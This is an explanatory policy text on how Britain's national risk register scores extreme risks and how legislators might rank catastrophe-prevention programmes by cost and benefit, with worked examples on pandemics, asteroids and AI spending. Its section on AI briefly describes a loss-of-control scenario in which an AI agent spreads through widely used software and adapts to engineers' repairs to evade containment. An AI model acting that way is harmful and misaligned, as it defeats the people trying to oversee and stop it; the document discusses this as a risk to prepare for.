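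Members should then check whether their decision would change anywhere within the range. Suppose they consider a preparedness measure worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000 a year, a threshold they might get by comparing the measure's cost with the expected loss. Converted to constant annual rates, the tournament's median forecasts for catastrophe were about 1 in 830 for superforecasters and 1 in 350 for experts. Both are above the threshold, so the committee can go ahead without deciding who is right. If the threshold were 1 in 500, the measure would be worthwhile only on the experts' figure. The committee would then have good reason to spend a session on why the two groups disagree, or to look for a cheaper version of the measure that is worthwhile on either figure.

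## Scoring extreme risks in a national risk register

Britain has published a national risk register since 2008, with enough detail about the method for outsiders to check the scoring. The July 2026 edition covers 87 single risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). It is a useful example of how governments compare very different emergencies and what happens to the largest risks in that comparison.

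### How a risk gets its score

The government department or agency responsible for each risk first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without electricity or telecommunications for several weeks. The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious risks, because those can change much more quickly. For a possible attack, officials consider whether anyone intends it, whether they could carry it out, and how vulnerable the target is.

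Officials score the impact on seven dimensions and combine the results into one score. The dimensions are human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In 2015 they took a simple average of five dimensions, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. An event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would have averaged 1.8. The 2026 guide describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences", so mild effects of one kind should not offset severe effects of another.

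The table combines the likelihood bands in the 2026 guide with example impact thresholds that the Cabinet Office published in 2025. Likelihood and impact have separate scores, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
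| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials plot the two scores on a matrix of 25 boxes. Under an older internal guide to the classified assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk's position on the matrix could affect whether it got a specific plan. The most serious risks were likely to need one, while generic plans would do for risks with limited or moderate impact. Officials decided case by case for severe but unlikely risks.

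### What happens to the largest risks

Suppose there is a 0.3% chance each year that a dangerous pathogen is released and causes a national disaster. If the danger is a terrorist attack, the risk is assessed over two years, which makes it about 0.6% and gives it a likelihood score of 2. If the danger is a laboratory accident, it is assessed over five years, which makes it about 1.5% and gives it a score of 3. The Cabinet Office uses one scale for both kinds of risk so that readers can compare them, but they can't do that properly until they convert the figures to the same period.

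A bigger problem is that the top band of the impact scale has no upper limit. A dam collapse that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed 20 million would both score 5 on deaths. If each had a 0.1% chance of happening within five years, they would be in the same box on the matrix, even though the expected deaths would be 2 for the dam and 20,000 for the pandemic.

The upper limit of each band for deaths is five times that of the band below, except for the last band, which has no upper limit. If the pattern continued, band 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, the UK's Covid-19 deaths would fall in band 8, and the death of everyone in the country, about 69 million people, would fall in band 11. A committee deciding how much to spend on prevention needs these extra bands, although emergency planners may not, since anything above band 5 would probably take every resource they have.

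The lowest likelihood band is also very broad. It covers any risk with a chance under 0.2% over five years, or less than about 1 in 2,500 a year. The internal guide generally excluded risks with a chance below 1 in 100,000 in the next year. If that threshold still applies, the lowest band can contain accidents and natural hazards whose probabilities differ by a factor of 40, while each of the next three bands covers a factor of five. The guide also wrote 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, a mistake that is easy to miss with numbers this small.

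Officials could also leave out a risk because there was too little evidence to assess it. Under that rule, they could have excluded mirror life and a full loss of control over AI, however severe the consequences. Excluded risks went on a list for later review. A committee choosing its own watch list should ask to see the current list of excluded risks.

Even a risk that gets into the register may appear in a mild form. In the 2025 edition, an accidental release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory scores 1 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which suggests a small outbreak. The register covers the possibility of something much worse in a separate pandemic entry, which has the top impact score. But a legislator who looked up laboratory accidents while considering a budget for inspections could easily conclude that inspections might prevent a few dozen deaths at most.

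The scores also mainly measure effects within the UK. The 2025 edition puts a nuclear miscalculation between other countries in the same box as severe cold and snow. That may be right for the scenario officials chose, since some nuclear exchanges would be small and far away, but it would badly understate the impact of a war that caused worldwide famine.

### Covid-19 and the figure of 100 deaths

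The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases, a category that included new coronaviruses. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population would have symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. An emerging disease might cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19.

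The House of Lords committee on extreme risks contrasted the actual death toll with the figure of 100. The comparison is fair, but the toll was well within the range for influenza. Officials had a reasonable idea of how many people a respiratory pandemic could kill, but wrongly assumed it would be influenza. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's civil contingencies secretariat, told the committee there had been "absolute consensus" about this. The biosecurity expert Piers Millett said senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions.

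They had some warning. In 2016 officials rehearsed a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, caused by another coronavirus. The exercise, called Alice, showed a need for clearer choices between quarantine and self-isolation and for instructions on protective equipment. The register published the following year still listed up to 100 deaths for emerging diseases.

A high score didn't ensure good preparation either. The government had ranked pandemic influenza in its top tier of security risks since 2010, but another 2016 exercise, Cygnus, showed that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part, told the Lords there had been a "lack of will" to apply the lessons because the European Union referendum and Brexit were competing for attention.

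In 2023 the Cabinet Office replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one. The 2026 edition uses "disease X", an unknown pathogen that could make up to half the population ill. The scenario scores 5 for impact and has a 5–25% chance of occurring over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. This is an improvement because planners no longer have to guess which family of viruses will cause the next pandemic. A committee can check other scenarios for the same mistake by asking what else could cause each disaster and whether the existing plan would still work.

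### The Lords inquiry and the 2026 edition

The Lords committee found that the assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and dealt poorly with chronic risks and with failures that spread from one system to another. It thought that scoring likelihood and impact might itself mislead officials by giving them too much confidence in their priorities.

The committee wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting individual emergencies and more into general resilience, the ability to cope with many kinds of shock. It called for regular independent audits, much less secrecy, and a more dynamic assessment tied directly to preparation. It also wanted the government to tell the public how to prepare, in a brochure published every two years and modelled on Sweden's *If Crisis or War Comes*.

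The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) described improvements already under way. Later editions of the register are better evidence of what changed. In July 2026 ministers promised a national campaign to help households prepare, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*.

| Criticism or request | Position in 2026 | Met? |
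|---|---|---|
| Ignores failures that spread | Eight linked scenarios alongside 87 single risks | Partly |
| Neglects chronic risks | A separate analysis, and departments must show how chronic risks affect acute ones | Mostly |
| Too static | Officials can update risks whenever evidence changes | Mostly |
| Too secret | The public register follows the classified assessment, with some sensitive risks grouped or withheld | Mostly |
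| Scores create false confidence | The matrix remains, with ranges to show uncertainty | Partly |
| Public needs a regular brochure | A national campaign promised for later in the year | Partly |
| Biased against unlikely, high-impact risks | Longer period for accidents and natural hazards, but the same kind of scenario and the same matrix | Only slightly |

Assessing likelihood over five years instead of two helps a little. An accident with a 0.1% chance each year falls just inside the lowest likelihood band over two years and moves up a band over five. But officials still exclude highly unlikely versions of a risk when they write the scenario, so the worst cases may never be scored.

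The ranges are useful because a single dot on the matrix would lead readers to think the government knew far more than it does. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the likelihood of a digital outage runs from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic, which covers nine of the 25 boxes.

### Where AI belongs

The register first classed AI as a chronic risk in August 2023. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the document "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it (Tech Monitor, *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed*, 2023). In July 2026 Jones, by then a minister, updated Parliament on the new edition. The accompanying guide still lists AI as a chronic risk.

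The main public assessment of AI is therefore in the UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025, which gives no scores for likelihood or impact. For each risk, officials reviewed the evidence, used scenarios and workshops to consider possible futures, and mapped connections with other risks. The AI analysis covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud and disinformation. It also notes that people might use AI to design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, but it includes no scenario in which people lose control of AI.

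In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that they were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He gave no estimate of their likelihood or impact. A committee could ask to read the department's register in private, as the Lords committee did with the classified national assessment.

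There are good reasons to treat AI as a chronic risk. Officials argue that ordinary scoring works less well for problems that last for years and affect many systems at once. Nobody has a defensible estimate of how likely a loss of control of AI is. RAND's team declined to base its ranking on probabilities for similar reasons. The register is also meant for emergency planners, who prepare mainly for consequences that many disasters share. A hospital without power needs a generator whether the cause was a storm, a hostile state or an AI agent. AI still influences the register because departments have to consider how it affects the acute risks they are responsible for.

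This argument was stronger in 2023. The AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 was sudden and needed an emergency response, as acute risks do. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October the government announced it was preparing for "serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems". If such an incident is worth preparing for, it deserves an entry in the main register of emergencies.

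Planning for shared consequences also works less well when the cause can respond to what people do. Unlike a storm, an AI agent running on many computers might adapt to engineers' repairs by finding another way in. Responders would have to locate the agent, cut off its access and know whom to call at the company that made it. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND research commissioned by the government recommended a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and fast, flexible containment measures. Register entries list the capabilities needed for a response, so an entry for AI would prompt departments to check whether they had them.

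The shortage of evidence is a weaker objection than it seems, because officials already score disease X, which nobody has identified. Past pandemics make disease X easier to score, but the register also includes very uncertain scores, such as the nine-box range for a digital outage.

Better records of AI incidents would also help. Ministers are considering how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that there was no timetable and that the duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, officials could still miss incidents inside AI companies, where some of the most serious ones have begun.

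On balance, AI belongs in both the risk register and the Chronic Risks Analysis. The gradual transfer of decisions to AI fits the Chronic Risks Analysis, although the government has promised only one new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. The register should have an entry for a sudden incident. Its reasonable worst case might be AI agents that spread through widely used software, disrupt public services and take weeks to remove. Officials should probably assess this risk over two years even if nobody intends any harm, because the shorter period is meant for risks that change quickly. A permanent loss of control would be far more severe than that scenario and would still need a separate assessment.

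### Other countries, and a possible remedy

The United States has also separated sudden risks from continuing ones. Its Strategic National Risk Assessment, described in *SNRA Findings* (2015), mostly covered "contingent" risks, events that may or may not happen. It left "persistent" risks, which are always part of national life, to other studies planned for a larger assessment.

If the work is divided this way, one part may arrive late. Britain's chronic risks last had full entries in the register in 2020, and the government did not publish a full replacement until 2025.

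In a 2023 article in *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson concluded that national risk assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks and seldom justify the assumptions behind their rankings. Using example risks, they showed that the results changed with the time horizon, discount rate, choice of scenario and decision rule. Even when they discounted future harm heavily and counted only people alive today, global catastrophes mattered far more than their absence from national risk registers suggests. They wanted governments to discuss these assumptions openly with experts and the public.

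Britain's register includes pandemics, large chemical and biological attacks, and nuclear miscalculation, but readers see only one main scenario for each. A committee could ask the government to add an extreme scenario to the few entries that need one, with a rough annual probability and an uncapped estimate of deaths.

The engineered pathogen in the earlier illustration has a 0.01% chance of escaping control each year. If an escape would kill a tenth of the UK's population, or about 7 million people, the expected loss is 700 deaths a year. An accident with a 10% chance over five years of killing 1,500 people has an expected loss of about 30 deaths a year. On the present matrix both would get the top score for deaths, but the accident would score 4 for likelihood and the pathogen 1, so the accident would look more urgent.

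## Ranking extreme risks against present harms by cost and benefit

A committee needs to rank programmes by what they achieve per pound, rather than risks by their size. The engineered pathogen is a bigger risk than the accident, but if £10 million of inspections would prevent most of the accident's deaths, and nobody knew how to make the pathogen less likely for that sum, the money should go on inspections.

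Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, express this as a formula. An analyst divides the amount by which a programme reduces the probability of a catastrophe by the programme's cost, then multiplies the result by the severity of the catastrophe. They compare choosing programmes on a fixed budget to packing a knapsack, where a large item may be useful but take up room that several smaller items would fill better.

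### Putting a value on lives and on time

To compare lives saved with money spent, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay £200 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. Analysts estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

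The method works best for small risks. Someone who would pay £200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death could not usually pay the equivalent £1 million to avoid a 1 in 2 chance. The figure becomes a worse guide to what people could pay as the risk to each person grows.

The discount rate lets benefits that arrive in different years be compared. In February 2026 the British rate for short-term proposals was 3.5% a year after inflation, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. An independent review, *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, attributes 0.5% to people preferring to have things sooner, 2% to the fact that they will probably be richer later and value an extra pound less, and 1% to the chance that a catastrophe might wipe out the benefits. The Treasury has used 1.5% for health, leaving out the 2% for growing wealth, because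 a year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

The Treasury's allowance for catastrophe is awkward to apply to a programme meant to prevent one. Although the allowance also covers upheavals well short of a global catastrophe, a programme that reduced the risk would make every other long-term project more valuable, and the usual calculation leaves out this benefit.

### A worked example

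Suppose a country of 68 million people faces a 1% chance, over the next ten years, of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of them, or 6.8 million. The expected loss is 68,000 deaths. A £2 billion programme would cut the chance by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, and so save 6,800 lives on average. If the government spent the same £2 billion on reducing a present harm, it could save 250 lives a year, or 2,500 over the decade.

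The catastrophe programme saves a life for about £294,000 and the other programme for £800,000. If a statistical life is valued at £2 million, their benefits are £13.6 billion and £5 billion. Both exceed the cost, so a government that can afford both should run both. If it can afford only one, the catastrophe programme is the better choice by this calculation.

The two programmes differ greatly in a way the average does not show. The present-harm programme saves people every year. The catastrophe programme has a 0.1% chance of saving 6.8 million people and a 99.9% chance of making no difference. It makes no difference if the catastrophe was never going to happen or if it happens despite the programme, so the minister who funded it would almost certainly never be able to point to anyone it had saved.

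The ranking reverses if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.37%, because cutting it by a tenth would then save fewer than 2,500 lives. The ranking depends just as much on how far the programme cuts the risk, and that estimate is often less reliable than the estimate of the risk itself.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Cut in that chance needed to save 2,500 lives |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
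| 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.37% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.03% | Impossible, since removing the whole risk would save only 2,040 |

In every row where a reduction this large is possible, the programme has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.037 percentage points, or 1 in 2,700. A committee can ask witnesses whether the programme would achieve that.

Now suppose the catastrophe would come in thirty years, but the government has to pay for the programme today. The table shows the number of lives each programme saves after discounting, with each year's 250 lives counted at the end of the year.

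| | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe programme | 6,800 | 4,350 | 2,423 |
| Present-harm programme | 2,500 | 2,306 | 2,079 |
| Chance of catastrophe at which they tie | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.86% |

An easy mistake is to discount the catastrophe programme but not the other one. At 3.5%, this puts the catastrophe programme behind, by 2,423 lives to 2,500, whereas discounting both keeps it narrowly ahead. The lower rate is better for comparing lives, because most of the 3.5% reflects the falling value of an extra pound as people get richer. An analyst who first converts the lives into money can use the higher rate, but should then let the value of a statistical life rise with incomes, which largely cancels the difference between the rates.

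A committee shouldn't treat the resulting order as final. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025*, the Treasury doesn't simply rank projects by their ratio of benefits to costs, and it rejects arbitrary thresholds for that ratio. The same caution makes sense here because one programme's benefit is calculated from a count of deaths and the other's from two guesses.

### Posner, Matheny and the asteroids

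Asteroids were the first test case for much of this work because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner suggested that spending on prevention should equal the cost of a disaster multiplied by its probability, according to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*. He wanted to show that the United States was spending too little on asteroid detection, at roughly $4 million a year.

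Posner's formula gives the value of eliminating a risk entirely, so it is too generous as a budget rule for programmes that remove only part of the risk. In the invented example, it would justify spending £136 billion, the value of preventing all 68,000 expected deaths, when the only programme available removes a tenth of the risk and is worth £13.6 billion.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, included the value of all the future human lives that an extinction would prevent. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last about as long as its relative *Homo erectus*, and he did not discount future lives. On these assumptions, halving the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century appeared to be worth far more than it would cost.

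Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimated the cost per expected life saved of the asteroid surveys that governments had funded, which cost about $600 million in total. Before the surveys, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000. Such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed that early detection would give a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. Multiplying the three figures gives 19,000 expected lives saved, at about $31,600 each, not counting future generations. This is cheap by the standards of American regulation, though the best charities save a life for about $3,500. The 1 in 20 figure is a placeholder, but even at 1 in 1,000 the surveys would have cost about $1.6 million per life, well under the official American values for a life.

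Newberry's figures for extinction are much less stable. The surveys cost about $18,000 for each life saved, counting future lives, if humanity stays on Earth, but each dollar saves about 500 million future lives if humanity spreads through the Solar System. The whole difference comes from the assumption about space settlement, since the telescopes and asteroids are the same in both cases.

*Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, a newer study from the Darden School of Business by the decision analyst Asa Palley and colleagues, examined the asteroids that remained to be found. It found that those under 140 metres across now pose a greater combined threat than those over 500 metres, partly because astronomers have already located almost all the large ones. A ground-based telescope in Chile, costing about $700 million, was worth building if a life was valued at more than $1.18 million.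 Adding an $800 million space telescope was worthwhile if a life was valued at more than $3 million. The US road safety agency uses about $14.2 million, well above both thresholds. The study also shows that a ranking needs updating, because money spent on the largest danger can leave a smaller one as the better target for further spending.

### The case that doesn't need distant generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American's chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years would then be about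 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed programme covers vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

1. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk by at least 0.055 points.
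2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year would reduce it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

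The calculation is cautious in most respects, but the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points has little support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their conservative values, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's estimates are right. If the true risk is ten times lower, the programme has to remove a third of it to break even, which is much harder.

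A programme can pass the test and still rank below others. On the cautious assumptions, this one costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved, before discounting. A programme against a present harm that saved lives for $1 million each would rank above it. A committee should also ask for a separate calculation for each part of the programme, since the whole could pass even if one part would fail on its own.

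The pandemic measures have the firmest support, because the argument for them doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another pandemic on that scale by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, so this would reduce the risk by about a fifth.

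Shulman and Thornley leave distant generations out of the main calculation because treating the loss of all future people as an overwhelming moral disaster would justify almost any sacrifice now for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and it would soon lose office. Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much to give to the distant future. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could start to rebuild.

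### How much to spend on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what response to the risk from advanced AI would be comparable to the American response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large.

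With a life valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's output. But money may not buy much safety, so Jones's model weighs the loss of consumption now against the fall in risk that the money achieves. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

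The full model gives a higher figure. In the main case, the risk over ten years is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year for a decade. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varied assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. None of these figures counts future generations.

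In a third of the runs, however, the right amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If the other values stay as they are in the main case, spending is not worthwhile when the risk over the decade is below roughly 0.3%.

The average of 8.1% therefore reflects the ranges Jones chose more than evidence about AI. He let the risk vary evenly between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that money could remove between none and all, without data favouring those ranges over others. Nobody has measured how much an extra billion pounds of safety research lowers the risk. The model also has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the possibility of one country spending on safety while another races ahead. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact figure.

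The model gives stronger support for raising spending than for any particular amount. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. One per cent of American output is nearly $300 billion, about 3,000 times as much. Even if Jones's estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be a case for spending more. Because the model's results depend so heavily on which safety measures work, a legislature could reasonably begin with a much smaller increase and pay for research to find out.

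In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring, and found that it could be surprisingly high if AI also helped people live longer. An extension of that work, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. An analyst who compares only building AI now with never building it can easily miss an option that sacrifices less.

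### Fat tails

These calculations assume a single size of catastrophe, but real catastrophes vary in size. Suppose an event that kills 1,000 people has a 10% chance of happening each year, and each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event five times rarer. Events that kill 1,000 people then have an expected loss of 100 deaths a year, those that kill 10,000 have 200, and those that kill 10 million have 1,600. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Most of the expected loss comes from the rarest events, for which there is the least evidence. If each tenfold rise made an event a hundred times rarer, the largest events would add little to the expected loss.

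In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the amount society should pay to reduce the risk of climate change has no upper limit if the tail is fat enough and the loss of welfare grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result depends on special assumptions. An analyst who puts any finite value on the worst outcome gets a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on the value chosen.

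Weitzman's result is a good reason to distrust a calculation that uses only a typical bad outcome. If officials estimate a programme's benefits from the reasonable worst-case scenario, they may leave out most of its value, so a committee should ask them to repeat the calculation with an extreme scenario. The result is a poor guide to how much to spend, however, because no government can pay an unlimited amount, least of all for several risks at once.

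### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A government may be wrong to fund every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with an example of two catastrophes that are certain to happen unless prevented. Each would halve future consumption, so together they would reduce it to a quarter. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future.

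When society faces both catastrophes, it would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one of them, so each programme looks worthwhile by itself. But it would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, doing nothing scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73, and preventing only one scores −4.62, the best result. Paying for the first programme leaves people poorer, so the second payment hurts more. The first programme also makes their future more comfortable, so they gain less from the second.

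Using what they call rough numbers, Martin and Pindyck then applied the method to seven dangers: a severe virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The best combination to prevent depended on how strongly society dislikes large losses. A society with a moderate dislike of them should prevent all except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. One with a stronger dislike should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Preventing climate catastrophe became a higher priority because Martin and Pindyck modelled it as rare and severe, and bioterrorism as more frequent and much milder.

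This matters less for ordinary budgets. A £2 billion programme is a tiny part of a large country's economy, so a committee can safely assess a few of that size separately. The problem becomes serious at the scale of Jones's estimates. If one economist recommends spending 8% of output on AI, and others do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, it would be a mistake to simply add up the figures.

Smaller programmes can still overlap, so that funding one reduces the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the risk of catastrophe 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove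 only another 0.25 points. A committee should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining programmes each time it funds one.

### Objections

Many people first object that the probabilities are invented, and multiplying a guess by an official value of life can make it look like a measurement. The break-even point addresses much of this problem, because members who can't agree whether the chance is 0.5% or 5% may all agree that it is above 0.37%. If they can't agree on that either, the calculation hasn't settled the matter, and the committee should say so.

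The worry that tiny chances of vast harm will dominate every decision is harder to answer. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation in which humanity lasts another 50 million years and 3 quadrillion people are born. Valuing each life at only $50,000 would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the size of the world economy. The same reasoning would justify spending the whole budget on any disaster, however unlikely, if the harm it described were large enough.

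A government that ignores every probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, would ignore a thousand separate dangers with a chance of 1 in 2 million each, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 2,000. Limiting how much harm it counts works better. Baum and Barrett compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the gamble saves 0.8 of a life on average, so the certain rescue is better. If a trillion future people count as well, the gamble saves about 100 lives on average. Even then, Baum and Barrett don't think the gamble is clearly better, because saving one person may also have effects that last into the distant future.

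Asking for evidence that a programme works gives a committee further protection. Nobody could tell whether a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion or raises it by the same amount, so a committee has no reason to credit such a measure with any benefit. A cut of 1 in 2,700 is also hard to verify, but witnesses can at least debate how the measure would achieve it. A small probability of benefit can still justify a measure. A seat belt is very unlikely to save a particular driver on a given day, but governments require seat belts because they have good evidence of what happens over millions of journeys.

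**Unequal burdens.** Cost-benefit analysis counts every life equally. But the victims of a present harm may be poor, or may have suffered because the state approved a dangerous product, and a legislature could reasonably feel that it owes them more. It can give their lives more weight in the calculation. In the example, the lives saved from the present harm would have to count about 2.7 times as much as the others to reverse the ranking, and members can debate whether that is justified. However, a famine or pandemic would probably also hit the poorest people hardest.

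Burdens are also unequal between countries. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives, though the programme would protect people everywhere. On their conservative figures, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than it was worth if it paid alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

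**Whether future people count** involves two questions. The first is how to weigh harm to people who will be alive in the future. Most people agree that it is wrong to harm those who will be alive in a century, and the main dispute is how much to discount that harm. At a constant 3.5% a year, a death in 200 years counts for about a thousandth of a death today, and at 1.5% for about a twentieth. The second question is whether it is a loss if people are never born, and philosophers disagree about this much more. It matters for extinction, which would prevent all future births as well as kill everyone alive. Public opinion on extinction shifts easily. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when they were prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

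*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) shows how much depends on these questions. In its main model, which gives future lives full weight, halving all non-natural catastrophic risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. But at discount rates above 0.0001% a year, the model produces negative benefits for some levels of risk, which makes no sense. The article also gives two totals for the same years of life, one of at most $1,831 trillion and the other of at least $3,582 trillion. A committee would do better to calculate the benefits to people alive today first and report those to future generations separately. If the benefits to people alive today exceed a programme's cost, members don't have to decide how to value future lives.

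### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A committee with twenty proposals to review in one afternoon can't do all this for each of them. Many charitable funders use a simpler rule, which considers a problem's scale (how much harm it does), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* addresses questions of this kind, and notes that the subject was already on the agenda of NASA and Congress to some extent, despite a lack of funding.

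When its terms are defined carefully, the rule is the same calculation in three steps. The table applies it to the invented example, with made-up figures for existing spending and total deaths from the present harm.

| | Catastrophe | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: expected deaths over ten years | 68,000 | 20,000 |
| Existing spending over ten years | £1 billion | £20 billion |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from an extra £2 billion | 200% | 10% |
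| Tractability: share of deaths prevented by each 1% increase in spending | 0.05% | 1.25% |
| Lives saved by the extra £2 billion | 6,800 | 2,500 |

The last row is the product of scale, neglectedness and tractability. In this table, the present harm is 25 times more tractable, but the catastrophe is larger and so neglected that the same £2 billion triples the effort against it.

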